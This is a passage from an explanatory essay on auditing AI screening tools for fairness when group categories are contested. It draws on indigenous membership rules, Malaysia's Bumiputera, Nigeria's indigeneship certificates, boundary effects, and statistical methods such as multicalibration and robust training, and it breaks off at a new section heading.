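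*Census Enumeration and Group Conflict*, by the political scientists Evan Lieberman and Prerna Singh (2017), is the broadest test of this idea. They classified more than 1,000 census questionnaires from over 150 countries, covering two centuries, by whether they asked about ethnicity, race or religion. Counting these groups was associated with more competition and conflict between them, including ethnic civil war. Lieberman and Singh argue that official categories make the boundaries between groups firmer, and they use religious conflict in colonial India to show how this can happen.

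Governments don't choose their census questions at random. A country with serious ethnic tension has more reason to ask about ethnicity, so the tension may explain why the question is on the census. Statistical controls address this problem only as far as researchers can measure the tension beforehand.

Historians also disagree about how much the colonial censuses created. Norbert Peabody (2001) showed that officials in Marwar, in what is now Rajasthan, were listing households by caste in the seventeenth century, long before British rule.

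*Diversity, Violence, and Recognition* (2020), by Elisabeth King and Cyrus Samii, gives some reason to doubt that official categories generally make conflict worse. Among countries that had recently been through conflict, they found that those that formally recognised ethnic groups in constitutions or peace agreements tended to have less violence afterwards, mainly where the country's leader came from the largest group. But recognition is a broader policy than counting, and the study has a selection problem of its own, because leaders may recognise groups only where it is safe to do so.

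How a government uses its categories may matter at least as much as counting people by them. Censuses in colonial Punjab recorded caste before 1901, but the big shift in people's answers came after the land law. Publishing audit results by community is therefore probably riskier than asking applicants their caste in confidence.

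## What is different about indigenous and regional groups?

Officials can list castes or races and then disagree with people about which one they belong to, but many indigenous peoples have governments that keep their own membership lists. Regional groups depend on borders, so a government that redraws a border can put thousands of people in a different group even though none of them has moved or changed an answer on a form.

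### Five tests of indigenous status

Governments, courts and indigenous peoples use five main tests, alone or in combination, to decide who is indigenous: descent from an indigenous ancestor, self-identification, acceptance by an indigenous community, ties to a particular territory, and citizenship of an indigenous political body such as a tribe.

These tests pick out different people. A woman with one indigenous great-great-grandmother meets a descent test and may well identify as indigenous, but may be unknown to any indigenous community. A child adopted by an indigenous couple can grow up fully accepted by the community without having indigenous descent. A tribal citizen whose parents moved to a city may never have lived on the tribe's land. Someone the state took from an indigenous family in infancy has indigenous descent but may be unable to prove it.

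Article 33 of the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples (2007) gives these peoples "the right to determine their own identity or membership" according to their customs. Asia Pacific Forum's *The United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples*, a manual for human rights bodies, discusses this alongside an older treaty, ILO Convention 169, which makes self-identification a "fundamental criterion" of who is indigenous. They conflict less than they seem to, because the convention is about which groups are indigenous and so doesn't entitle an individual to join a people that refuses to accept him.

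States don't always respect such refusals. Finland's Sámi, an indigenous people of the far north, elect their own parliament. In 2015 Finland's Supreme Administrative Court ordered the parliament to add dozens of people it had rejected to its electoral roll. The UN Human Rights Committee found in 2019 that this violated the Sámi's rights. An auditor who used the roll between 2015 and 2019 would have relied on a list that the Sámi's own institutions disputed.

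### Tribal citizens and census answers in the United States

The U.S. Census Bureau's *Facts for Features* (2023) reports that 1.5 million people identified as Cherokee, alone or with other groups, in the 2020 census. The Congressional Research Service's *American Indian, Alaska Native, and Tribal Population Data* (2024) reports that the Cherokee Nation, the largest of the three federally recognised Cherokee tribes, had about 450,000 enrolled members in 2023. The other two tribes are far smaller, so roughly two in three people who identified as Cherokee were not citizens of any Cherokee tribe.

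The gap between tribal enrollment and census counts is old and has probably widened. The Bureau of Indian Affairs' *How large is the national American Indian and Alaska Native population?* compares just under 2 million enrolled members of all tribes in 2005 with a census estimate of 4.5 million Native Americans in 2007. The census figure then rose 86.5%, from 5.2 million in 2010 to 9.7 million in 2020 (Indian Country Today), which is too fast for births to explain.

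Changes to the census form explain some of this. In 2020 the bureau gave people more room to write in their origins and added examples to the question, including "Aztec". Aztec then became the largest group among people who named a single American Indian or Alaska Native origin, with 387,122 responses, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Census Bureau Releases 2020 Census Population* (2023). The number who reported only a Latin American Indian origin rose by 344.7% to 766,112, the bureau found. These people may well be indigenous, but no federally recognised tribe has them on its roll.

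The census can't separate tribal citizens from everyone else. The Census Bureau tested a question about enrolment in 2017 but dropped it after meetings with tribal groups, according to USAFacts' *Native Americans and the US Census*. Tribes also differ in whom they enrol. Some require only descent, while others set a minimum "blood quantum" (the fraction of a person's ancestry that is Indian) of up to a half, according to the American Indian Policy Institute's *Demographics on American Indians & Alaska Natives*. Two people with the same fraction of Native ancestry can therefore differ in citizenship because their grandparents came from different tribes.

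In US law, tribal citizenship is a political status. In *Morton v. Mancari* (1974), non-Indian employees challenged a rule that favoured Indians for jobs at the Bureau of Indian Affairs. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the rule and found that it was not racial discrimination. The court reasoned in a footnote (reproduced in Federal Bar Association, 2013) that the preference covered only members of federally recognised tribes and so left out many people who were Indian by race, which made it "political rather than racial in nature".

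*Inextricably Political* (Krakoff, 2012) challenges the idea that a rule about Indians must be either racial or political. The court's distinction works reasonably well for deciding who may receive a federal benefit, because tribes have a legal relationship with the federal government. It is much less useful for an audit, because a recruiter who is prejudiced against Native Americans doesn't check whether an applicant is enrolled in a tribe, and software that marks down a reservation address will mark down everyone who lives there.

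Deferring to a tribe's own list can also be unjust. The Cherokee Nation once permitted slavery, and an 1866 treaty gave the people it had enslaved and their descendants the rights of citizens. In 2007 Cherokee voters removed some 2,800 of these descendants, known as the Freedmen, from the rolls because they had no Cherokee ancestor "by blood". A federal court restored their rights in 2017. An audit of a tribal programme between those years would have missed the Freedmen if it relied on the tribe's list.

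An auditor in the United States can ask applicants which tribe they identify with and, separately, whether they are enrolled. The first answer is suited to testing hiring software, and the second to checking a programme that the law reserves for tribal citizens. Enrolment also matters when the employer is on or near a reservation, because federal law allows such employers to prefer Indian applicants, and a high selection rate for those applicants may reflect that preference.

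### Australia and Canada

Since around 1980, Australian governments have generally used a three-part test, under which an Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander person must be of that descent, identify as such and be accepted by their community. The High Court used a similar test in 2020, when it held by four votes to three that Aboriginal Australians are not "aliens" under the constitution, even if they were born abroad and hold another citizenship.

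The Australian census asks people only whether they are of Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander origin, without applying the test. The number who said yes rose 25%, from about 649,000 in 2016 to 813,000 in 2021. According to the Australian Bureau of Statistics, births, deaths and migration accounted for less than half of the increase, and the rest came mainly from people who had not given this answer before.

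Such growth can change an audit's result. Suppose a tool selects 30 of 100 indigenous applicants and 40% of a much larger majority. The impact ratio is 0.75, so the tool fails the four-fifths rule. The next year, 25 people who used to tick "no" tick "yes", and the tool selects 13 of them. The group's selection rate becomes 43 of 125, or 34%, and the ratio rises to 0.86. The tool now passes, although it still selects only 30 of the original 100. The example is plausible, because studies of earlier Australian censuses found that people who had newly identified as indigenous were better off on average than those who had identified all along.

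All 25 may be sincere, and many may be recovering a history that their families had good reason to hide. From around 1910 to 1970, Australian authorities took many Aboriginal children from their parents, and the descendants of these children often lack both records of their ancestry and a community that remembers them. An auditor who required all three parts of the test would exclude some of these descendants.

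Canada's census also relies on self-identification. The number of people who called themselves Métis rose by about half in the ten years to 2016, and more than doubled in Quebec and the Atlantic provinces. The Métis are a people of mixed First Nations and European descent who formed their own communities, mostly on the western prairies. The Métis National Council says a distant indigenous ancestor is not enough to make someone Métis. The Supreme Court of Canada took a similar view in *R v Powley* (2003), requiring self-identification, an ancestral link to a historic Métis community and acceptance by its modern successor.

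False claims of indigenous identity became a national scandal in Canada in 2021, when the broadcaster CBC reported that it could find no indigenous ancestry for a prominent health researcher at the University of Saskatchewan. The researcher disputed the report but left the university the next year, and similar reports about other well-known Canadians followed. Until then, institutions had largely taken applicants' word when awarding jobs, research grants and scholarships meant for indigenous people. In 2022 the University of Saskatchewan adopted a policy that asks for documents from an indigenous nation or community. Many other universities have tightened their rules, and the federal research funders now ask applicants for indigenous awards to show citizenship or membership.

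The Canadian government aims to award at least 5% of the value of its contracts to indigenous businesses, and it has faced complaints that the money went to companies with only nominal indigenous owners. It has removed companies from its directory of eligible firms and says it wants indigenous organisations to take over checking which firms are eligible.

Indigenous organisations can also be deceived. In 2024 a judge in Nunavut sentenced a woman to three years in prison for fraud. She had enrolled her twin daughters as Inuit children with the body that administers the Inuit land claim, and they then received scholarships for Inuit students. An auditor who copied the body's list while the twins were enrolled would have counted them as Inuit.

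Stricter proof reduces false claims, but it also excludes people who lost their papers because of state policies. For example, between the 1950s and 1980s, Canadian welfare agencies placed thousands of indigenous children with non-indigenous families. Canada's federal government also keeps a register of "status Indians" under the Indian Act, while many First Nations control their own membership lists, so a person can be on one list but not the other. An auditor has to state which list the audit uses, and Article 33 of the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples favours the nation's own.

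### When the state calls the majority indigenous

Some governments deny that any of their citizens are more indigenous than others. India recognises Scheduled Tribes but holds that all its people are indigenous. Bangladesh prefers terms such as "minor races" for the peoples of its south-eastern hills. In these countries an auditor can find an official list of minorities, but calling them "indigenous" contradicts the government's position.

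Malaysia has the opposite dispute, because its most favoured category covers most of the population. Bumiputera ("sons of the soil") are Malays and the native peoples of Sabah and Sarawak, the two states on Borneo, and make up about 70% of citizens. The constitution does not use the word, but Article 153 protects the "special position" of Malays and natives of the two states, and lets the government reserve public jobs, scholarships and business licences for them.

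Article 160 of Malaysia's constitution defines a Malay as a person who professes Islam, habitually speaks Malay and follows Malay custom. The person must also have been born or settled in Malaya or Singapore by independence in 1957, or descend from someone who was. This is mostly a test of religion and culture. The grandchild of a Muslim who moved from Java in the 1930s qualifies, while members of a Chinese family that has lived in Malacca for 400 years don't unless they convert and adopt Malay customs. A Malay who leaves Islam no longer fits the definition, though in practice the authorities make leaving very difficult.

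Legislation has changed other group boundaries. The constitution used to require natives of Sarawak to be descended "exclusively" from listed peoples, so a child with one native parent and one Chinese parent did not count. An amendment that Parliament passed in December 2021 lets Sarawak's legislature set the definition.

The Orang Asli, roughly 200,000 people on the Malay peninsula, have the strongest claim to be indigenous in the sense of the UN declaration. Officials usually count them as Bumiputera, but Article 153 does not mention them, and they are among the poorest people in the country.

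Suppose a tool screens 1,000 applicants in Malaysia. It selects 300 of 600 Malays (50%), 28 of 80 natives of Sabah and Sarawak (35%), 5 of 20 Orang Asli (25%) and 150 of 300 others (50%). An audit that compares Bumiputera (the first three groups) with everyone else finds rates of 48% and 50%, a ratio of 0.95. If the audit separates the groups, the ratio is 0.70 for the natives of Sabah and Sarawak and 0.50 for the Orang Asli, though 20 applicants are too few to prove much.

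An audit should include Malays even though the state favours them. The economists Hwok-Aun Lee and Muhammed Abdul Khalid sent applications from invented, equally qualified graduates to private employers in Malaysia. About 22% of those with Chinese names led to an interview call, compared with about 4% of those with Malay names. The law helps Malays get government jobs but does little about private employers, which are the most likely to buy screening software.

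### Origin and residence in Nigeria

The Nigerian constitution requires the make-up of the federal government to reflect the country's "federal character", so that people from a few states or ethnic groups do not dominate it. The Federal Character Commission's *Guiding Principle and Formulae for the Distribution of All Cadres of Posts* (1997) sets a target of 2.75% of the posts in every federal body for the indigenes of each of the 36 states, and 1% for those of the capital territory. The commission may allow a range around these figures.

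Nigeria's formula for sharing out public posts gives every state an equal share, whatever its size. At the last census, in 2006, Kano had 9.4 million people and Bayelsa 1.7 million. If an agency fills 4,000 posts by the formula, each state gets 110. If 11,000 people from one state apply and 2,200 from another, their selection rates are 1% and 5%. The impact ratio is then 0.20, so the agency fails the four-fifths rule by following the law. An auditor has to decide whether to test that states get their legal shares or that applicants have equal chances, since an employer usually can't achieve both.

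The formula applies to indigenes, not residents. Under Section 318 of the constitution, which ICT Policy Africa reproduces, a person belongs to a state if a parent or grandparent was a member of a community indigenous to it. The section does not list those communities. Local governments decide who counts as indigenous by issuing certificates of indigeneity.

Human Rights Watch studied the system in four states in late 2005 and found that local officials generally had no written criteria and that people they refused had no realistic appeal. One Igbo lawyer in Kaduna was born in Plateau State, where his father had moved at 13, and had spent his whole life in the north, but officials would still trace him to the south-east, which he hardly knew. Families who no longer remember where their ancestors came from may be unable to get a certificate anywhere. Without one they cannot apply for federal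 jobs, so they are missing from any audit of the agency's applicants.

A certificate doesn't always settle whether someone is an indigene either. A professor on a university admissions committee in Kaduna State described rejecting a qualified applicant who was born there and held a certificate. Because he had a Yoruba name, from the south-west, and his family rented its home, the committee suspected a bribe and decided that he was "not behaving like an indigene". Officials in Katsina refused a certificate to a Christian woman because her head was uncovered in her photograph, then gave her one after she sent a picture in a headscarf. In both cases, officials relied on observer classification while appearing to check documents.

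These interviews are 20 years old, and Human Rights Watch chose places where the issue was contentious. But the UK Home Office's *Country policy and information note* (2024) still describes local officials' discretion over certificates as a source of exclusion, though it reports little discrimination against non-indigenes in Lagos and Abuja. The commission also still polices recruitment. In October 2026 it asked the customs service to suspend training for its new recruits, and the service promised to reinstate candidates it had wrongly excluded, according to Onuado's *Customs Recruitment* (2026).

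Ahiuma-Young (2026) reports in *Federal Character Commission must embrace AI to ensure fairness* that the head of the Digital Bridge Institute, a training body, urged the commission in July 2026 to use AI in recruitment and compliance checks. Software could count posts by state faster than clerks do, but it would rely on the same certificates.

The constitution also supports using residence instead. Section 15, as given in Constitute's *Nigeria 1999 (rev. 2023)*, prohibits discrimination by place of origin and tells the state to secure full residence rights for every citizen throughout the country. In 2025 Benjamin Kalu, the deputy speaker of the House of Representatives, sponsored a bill to put this into practice. It would have granted indigene status in a state to anyone born there who had lived there for ten years, anyone who had lived in one of its local government areas and paid tax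 in the state for ten years, and any woman who had been married to an indigene for five years.

Kalu withdrew the bill on 29 July, only days after the public noticed it. allAfrica's *Nigeria: Why Indigeneship Bill Was Withdrawn* describes an outcry on social media, where some critics claimed the real aim was to let outsiders take over Lagos. Two lawmakers named on the bill denied sponsoring it, and a legislative research institute warned that people could end up as indigenes of two or more states. allAfrica's *Nigeria: NASS Transmits Constitution Amendment Bill* (2026) reports that the constitutional amendment sent to the state assemblies in September 2026 was about state police.

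An auditor who groups applicants only by origin or only by residence can miss discrimination that depends on both. Suppose 500 applicants live in each of two states, X and Y. In each state, 400 are indigenes and 100 have their origins in the other state. A tool selects half of those who live in their state of origin and a fifth of those who don't. The selection rate is then 44% for every state of origin and every state of residence, so neither grouping shows a disparity.

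| Grouping | Selection rates | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| By state of residence | X 44%, Y 44% | 1.00 |
| By state of origin | X 44%, Y 44% | 1.00 |
| By whether the two match | match 50%, differ 20% | 0.40 |

To find the gap, the auditor needs to record both facts about each person. This also applies outside Nigeria, wherever employers prefer locals to migrants from other parts of the same country.

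### Moving the boundary

Auditors have to sort addresses into regions, and their choice of borders can create or remove a gap between those regions, even though residence seems to be the easiest attribute to record because an address is hard to dispute.

Each cell in the grid below is a district with 100 applicants, and the number is how many of them a tool selects. The tool selects fewer applicants from the four districts in the middle, perhaps because people there speak a minority language.

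| | West | Centre-west | Centre-east | East |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1 (north)** | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| **Row 2** | 50 | 20 | 20 | 50 |
| **Row 3** | 50 | 20 | 20 | 50 |
| **Row 4 (south)** | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The next table groups the same 1,600 decisions into regions in four ways.

| Regions | Selection rates | Lowest impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Northern and southern halves | 42.5% each | 1.00 |
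| Four quarters | 42.5% each | 1.00 |
| West column, two centre columns, east column | 50%, 35%, 50% | 0.70 |
| The four middle districts and the rest | 20%, 50% | 0.40 |

Geographers call this the modifiable areal unit problem. It goes beyond merging groups, because the number of regions doesn't reliably predict what an audit will find. Two well-chosen regions show the whole gap, but four quarters hide it completely because their borders meet in the middle of the disadvantaged area and give each quarter an equal share of it. Many real borders divide a minority's homeland similarly, sometimes because a government wanted them to.

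The effect can be very large in real data. In 1979 the geographers Stan Openshaw and Peter Taylor combined the 99 counties of Iowa into larger zones in many ways. Depending on the zones, they could get almost any correlation between the share of elderly people and the Republican vote, from strongly negative to strongly positive.

An auditor can reduce the problem by keeping each applicant's district and testing more than one set of borders. This works best with many applicants, because very small districts cause the same false alarms as other small groups. If the report has to use a single set, the auditor should choose it before seeing the results and be able to defend it. State borders make sense when the audit concerns a state government's decisions. Language borders would fit better for a tool that reacts to accents or place names.

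The auditor also has to choose which year's map to use. Nigeria had three regions at independence in 1960 and now has 36 states. People whose ancestral land fell across a new border became outsiders in the places where they had always lived. After the government created new states in 1991, public employers dismissed many workers. An audit that compares years before and after such a change may find a gap that comes from the new borders.

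Campaigners have good reasons to want new borders. If Nigeria divided one state in two and again gave all states equal shares, each of the 37 would get about 2.68% of federal posts, so the two new states would together hold nearly twice the old state's share. The National Assembly's latest constitutional review received 56 requests for new states, according to *Many Nigerians want more states, but constitutional hurdles won't make it happen* (Majeed, 2026). Most will probably fail, but any that succeeds would change both the quota and the groups in an audit by state of origin, even if every applicant reported their origin truthfully.

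## Can an audit work without an agreed list of groups?

An auditor can do a lot without an agreed list. Computer scientists can check a huge number of overlapping groups at once, protect the worst-off people without knowing their groups, estimate people's groups from their names and addresses, and look for groups in patterns of segregation. But every method requires someone to make a choice that affects whom the audit protects.

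| Method | Guarantee | Cost | Remaining choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check many groups at once | No large gap in any group that the recorded attributes can describe | More data and computing | Which attributes to record, and how small a group may be |
| Protect the worst-off part of the data | A limit on the average error in any group above a minimum size | Usually some accuracy for everyone else | The minimum size |
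| Estimate groups from surname and address | Correct gaps only if the tool treats people with the same surname and address alike | Detailed census tables | Whose category scheme to use |
| Find groups in patterns of segregation | None so far | Detailed personal data | Which features and which map to use |

### Checking many groups at once

Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, imagine a population split evenly between black and white people, and between men and women within each race. A tool accepts every black man and every white woman, and rejects every black woman and every white man. Because it accepts half of each race and half of each sex, an audit by race and an audit by sex would both find equal acceptance rates.

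New York's rule would catch this, because it requires results for each combination of race and sex. With more attributes, there are soon too many combinations to list. If a form has 20 yes/no questions and a group can be defined by the answers to any number of them, there are about 3.5 billion possible groups.

An auditor also can't demand equal treatment for every possible set of people. Any tool that makes mistakes does badly by "the people it wrongly rejected", but nobody could have identified that group in advance. Kearns and colleagues therefore consider only groups that a fairly simple rule can pick out from the recorded attributes, such as "women over 50 from rural districts". They give each group a score:

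score = group's share of all applicants × difference between the group's selection rate and the overall rate

The tool passes if no group scores above a chosen limit. In the earlier example of 1,000 applicants, the tool selected 46% overall but only 20% of the 100 applicants in B2. B2's score is 0.1 × 0.26 = 0.026, which means the tool would have to select 26 more people from B2, or 2.6% of all applicants, to match the overall rate.

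The auditor can find the worst group without checking billions of them by training a second model to predict the tool's decisions from the protected attributes alone. If the decisions have nothing to do with those attributes, the second model can't do better than always guessing the more common decision. If it does better, the people it predicts will be rejected, or those it predicts will be accepted, form a group that the tool treats differently.

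Kearns and colleagues proved that this search is as hard as a well-known learning problem that no fast method can solve in every case. Ordinary learning methods often work well in practice, though, and the researchers applied them to a dataset about crime in US communities with 18 protected attributes. They also used the search in training, where one algorithm adjusts the model while another keeps looking for the group the model treats worst.

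According to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a 2019 follow-up by Kearns and colleagues found that standard fairness methods often met their targets for each attribute separately but left substantial gaps for combinations of attributes.

This approach suits disputed categories mainly because it allows groups to overlap. An auditor can test Kudmis, Kurmis and the two together without deciding whether they are one people. But the application form has to ask for the community's name, because a search cannot find a group that the data does not describe.

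The score also gives little weight to small groups. A tool that rejected all 20 members of a group would score only about 0.009 and would pass if the limit were 0.01. If the search may combine groups, B1 and B2 together score 0.028, slightly more than B2 alone, because B1 is also two selections short of the overall rate. The search would report the merged group, which hides how badly B2 did.

Lowering the limit protects smaller groups but takes more data. Measuring the scores twice as precisely takes about four times as many people. Adding attributes increases the data needed much less. Doubling the number of yes/no attributes squares the number of combinations but only about doubles the data needed. It can, however, make the search far slower.

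### Correcting predictions group by group

Some tools produce a probability, such as the chance that an applicant will repay a loan. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match what happens, so that about 60% of the applicants it gives a 60% chance of repaying do repay. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) defines multicalibration, which requires a model to be calibrated within every group in a large collection of overlapping groups.

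Suppose a model gives 1,000 applicants a 60% chance of repaying, and 600 of them repay. The model looks calibrated, but 200 applicants come from one rural district, and 160 of those (80%) repay. Among the other 800, 440 (55%) repay. A lender that required a 70% chance would turn down everyone from the district.

To repair the predictions, the algorithm repeatedly looks for a group, and a predicted value within it, where the prediction is wrong by more than a set tolerance, and corrects it. It raises the rural applicants with a 60% prediction to 80%. It may then find that the others' predictions are too high and lower them to 55%. One correction can upset the calibration of an overlapping group, so the algorithm continues until no group in the collection fails the test. This takes a limited number of rounds because each correction brings the predictions closer to the true probabilities.

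Multicalibration costs almost nothing in accuracy, which is unusual for a fairness constraint. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved that the repaired model can be nearly as accurate as the best model it is compared with, and sometimes more accurate. The main cost is data. The number of people their method needs grows in proportion to:

log(number of groups) / (tolerance^5.5 × smallest group's share^1.5)

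Squaring the number of groups only doubles this figure. Halving the smallest group's share nearly triples it, and halving the tolerance multiplies it by about 45. The computing time also grows with the number of groups, unless the collection's structure allows a faster method.

Multicalibration takes the recorded outcomes as given, so it can't correct for unfair treatment that shaped them. If lenders have charged one caste higher interest and more of its members have defaulted as a result, a perfectly calibrated model will predict a higher default rate for them, and the lender will keep refusing them loans. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues acknowledge this limit and say some situations may call for preferential treatment instead.

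### Protecting the worst-off without labels

A developer who has no group labels can train a model to do well on whichever part of the data it currently serves worst. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, developed an influential version of this idea, called distributionally robust training.

Ordinary training minimises the average error, so a small group has little influence on the result. In robust training, the developer decides how small a group to protect, say 20% of users, and the algorithm minimises the error under the worst mix of users within a limit set by that share. The limit is wide enough to include a population made up entirely of any one group of that size, so no such group can have a higher average error than the worst mix. In practice, the algorithm gives extra weight to the people for whom the model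 does badly.

Hashimoto and colleagues worried about services that retrain on data from their own users. In one simulation, two groups of 1,000 users started with equally good service, but small random differences led a few more people in one group to quit. Each retraining then favoured the other group a little more, and after 500 rounds the shrinking group had almost no users left. Robust training prevented this kind of spiral. It also made minority users more satisfied in a test of text autocompletion with paid online workers.

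The worst-off part of the data may not be a social group. Suppose a model makes errors on 100 of 1,000 people, and 30 of those errors affect a minority of 100. The minority's error rate is 30%, but the worst-off tenth of the data is the 100 people with errors, whose error rate is 100%. Seventy of them are outside the minority. Some may be there only because a clerk recorded the wrong outcome, and giving their records more weight in training would teach the model the clerk's mistakes.

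*AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than 20 methods for missing or partial group data, raises the same objection. One 2020 method it covers gives extra weight only to people whom a second model can pick out from their records. This should help with a clerk's random mistakes, because they follow no pattern that the second model could find.

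The choice of minimum group size is also political. The permitted change in the mix is (1/share − 1)², which is 16 for a group of 20% and 2,401 for a group of 2%. At 2%, a handful of extreme cases can dominate the training, so a developer will be tempted to choose a larger minimum and leave out the smallest communities. A regulator also cannot learn from this method whether Dalits or Afro-Brazilians fare worse than others, because it reports no results by group.

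### Estimating groups from surname and address

Proxy inference gives each person a probability of belonging to each group. It is better for an auditor to use these probabilities than to put everyone in their most likely group. The resident in the earlier example, with a 73% chance of belonging to B, then counts as 0.73 of a person in B's selection rate and 0.27 of a person in A's.

Suppose a tool selects 50% of applicants in group A and 30% in group B, an impact ratio of 0.60. The 1,000 applicants live in two neighbourhoods of 500 people. One is 70% A and the other is 70% B, and surnames add no information about group membership. The tool selects 220 people in the first neighbourhood and 180 in the second. Using the neighbourhood percentages as weights, the estimated selection rate for A is (0.7 × 220 + 0.3 × 180) / 500, or 41.6%, and the rate for B is 38.4%. The estimated ratio is 0.92,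 so a tool that fails the four-fifths rule appears to pass it, even though every probability is correct.

Proxy inference from surnames and addresses would give the right estimate if the tool treated everyone with the same surname and address alike. It is therefore good at catching tools that mark down certain names or neighbourhoods, but it can miss a tool that responds to something else linked to the group, such as accent or school.

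LinkedIn uses this method because only about 6% of its US members have told it their race or ethnicity. According to *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints*, one team holds the probabilities and another holds the scores from the AI system under test. They exchange encrypted tables, and the first team adds up the second's scores, weighted by the probabilities, without being able to read them. Only the results for whole groups are decrypted. The system deletes the individual estimates afterwards. It also randomly changes about 5% of self-reported answers, so that nobody can be sure what a particular member said.

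LinkedIn's 2024 report on the system left out the encrypted calculation. The 2026 report gives results from the full version for two AI systems and finds no statistically significant racial bias in either. For a system that recommends items to members, the researchers compared all six categories in the older federal standard. For a system that ranks members, they merged black, Hispanic and Native American members into one group and everyone else into another. Their test needs many cases where people from different groups appear next to each other in the ranking, and using six categories would have left too few cases for each comparison.

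This is a reasonable statistical argument, but the merger combines Asian and white members, so the test can't show whether the system treats the two groups differently. Even the six-category version has the same gaps for Dalits and Arabs as New York's list. The encryption protects members' privacy very well but doesn't affect which groups the audit compares. The researchers accept that the scheme is incomplete and doubt that the method would transfer easily to the EU, where countries have no common definition of ethnicity.

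### Letting segregation define the groups

In *Racial categories in machine learning*, Benthall and Haynes worry that using racial categories may entrench them, but also that a system that ignores race will reproduce racial inequality. They propose finding the groups that society actually separates and using those instead.

The method starts with data on each person's appearance, class and national origin. It adds up these features across the residents of each district to create a profile of the district. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical technique, then finds the combination of features on which the districts differ most. Each person gets a score on that combination, and a cut-off divides people into groups, which an auditor can use like any other protected groups. A second version uses pairs of people who know each other instead of districts.

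This method could suit places where official categories poorly reflect how people live. In an Indian state where Dalits live in separate hamlets, it might detect that division without a caste list, and it might show that some Dalit Christians live in the same hamlets. It could also reveal kinds of discrimination that no law yet recognises, which Benthall and Haynes count as a benefit.

They had not implemented or tested the method, and they accept that the groups it finds may not match any recognised racial category. In many cities, districts probably differ most by wealth, so the method might find groups based on class and miss a poor minority living among poor members of the majority. District boundaries could also change the result, as they did in the earlier example of 16 districts. The auditor would also need photographs or similar data on people's appearance, which may be more sensitive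 than a box ticked on a form.

### What if the recorded groups are wrong?

An auditor may have a list of groups but suspect that many people are recorded in the wrong group. The earlier formula for mislabelled groups works only if people with the wrong label fare the same as others in their true group. Wang, Guo and colleagues proved a limit that does not need this assumption, based on how much the recorded group differs from the true one (*Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups*, 2020).

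In the earlier example, 50 successful members of A declared themselves B2 and made up a third of its recorded members. B2's recorded selection rate could therefore be wrong by at most 33 percentage points. It was 47% instead of 20%, an error of 27 points. The limit holds even when people switch groups strategically, but it is too wide to determine whether a tool passes. To calculate it, the auditor would also need to know how many people had switched, which they could perhaps estimate by checking a small sample more carefully.

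Wang, Guo and colleagues also tested two ways to train a model that stays fair to the true groups. The first guards against every possible error in the group labels up to a set limit. The second uses a small sample of people whose recorded and true groups are both known. The researchers randomly changed the group labels of 10% to 50% of people in US census data about income and Taiwanese data about credit cards. With ordinary training, the model missed its fairness targets for the true groups by more as the errors increased. Both new methods met the targets on average but made more wrong predictions, especially the first, which is more cautious.

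The errors in these tests were random, so the tests don't show how well the methods work when people switch groups to gain a benefit. The methods also assume that somebody has already decided what the true groups are. In Brazil, that person would have to decide whether an applicant's own declaration or a panel's verdict determines the applicant's true group.

### Can one system be fair under every list?

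In *Fairness for Image Generation with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes*, Jalal, Karmalkar and colleagues (2021) looked for a kind of fairness that does not depend on the list of groups. They studied software that reconstructs a sharp photograph from a blurred one. A well-known program of this kind had turned a blurred picture of Barack Obama into a picture of a white man.

A natural requirement is that the software should be equally likely to reconstruct a person as a member of the right group, whichever group that is. Jalal and colleagues proved that if the software sometimes confuses South Asians and East Asians, it can't meet this requirement for both "white and Asian" and "white, South Asian and East Asian". Suppose it gets 80% of each of the three groups right, and reconstructs 10% of South Asians as East Asian and 10% of East Asians as South Asian. It is fair under the three-group list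 but unfair under the two-group list, because it gets 90% of Asians right and only 80% of white people.

A weaker requirement can hold for every list of groups at once. Take all the people whose photographs would produce the same blurred image. If 80% of them are white and 20% are Asian, the software should produce a white face 80% of the time and an Asian face 20% of the time. Software that picks the most likely answer would produce a white face every time. Jalal and colleagues proved that the only way to meet this requirement for all groupings is to choose at random among the possible originals according to how likely each one is, without using any information about anyone's group.

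Minorities still get worse results under this procedure. It makes about as many errors on the minority as on the majority, so the smaller group has a much higher error rate. In a test with 125 cats and 500 dogs, the researchers' version turned 70 cats into dogs (56%) and 59 dogs into cats (12%). The older program did worse for the minority, getting 101 cats and 10 dogs wrong.

The impossibility result does not apply to selection rates. A hiring tool that selects South Asians, East Asians and white people at the same rate also selects Asians as a whole at that rate. Jalal and colleagues left open whether their weaker kind of fairness has an equivalent for decisions such as hiring.

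### Asking who might be harmed

The statistical methods can only find groups that leave some trace in the data. In *Algorithmic Fairness Beyond Legally Protected Groups and When Group Labels Are Unknown*, Mahamadou, Gichoya and Trotsyuk (2025) tried asking people instead. They first reviewed 73 studies of fairness in healthcare AI published between 2020 and 2024. Of these, 66 (90%) used demographic groups, most often sex (49 studies) or race and ethnicity (47). Only 14 used social or economic groups, 10 used clinical ones, and none looked at disability.

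They then interviewed 28 patients, clinicians and developers about three AI tools at Stanford's hospital system. One tool identifies unnecessary blood tests, one looks for a rare heart condition, and one predicts which patients will soon be back in hospital. The interview questions included whether the tool was more likely to harm some patients than others.

Respondents identified 11 groups, few of which would appear on a census form. Clinicians worried that the blood-test tool would mislead doctors about patients on dialysis or blood thinners. A developer of the heart tool pointed out that a heart tracing that suggests disease in a person of northern European descent can be normal in a young black athlete. Patients and a clinician thought the readmission tool could work poorly for people with limited English, who may not understand their discharge instructions. None of the 73 studies had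 used limited English as a category.

The interviews can help auditors decide where to look, but the study did not test whether the tools treat these groups worse. The interviews also covered only one hospital system, which recruited the patients through its own partnership programme. The approach is still cheap, and it is useful because it starts with how a particular tool might go wrong. People can often agree on that even when they disagree about which groups deserve protection. An employer in India could ask Dalit job-seekers which details on an application form reveal their caste, and then test how its hiring tool handles those details.

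## Which groups is there moral reason to count?

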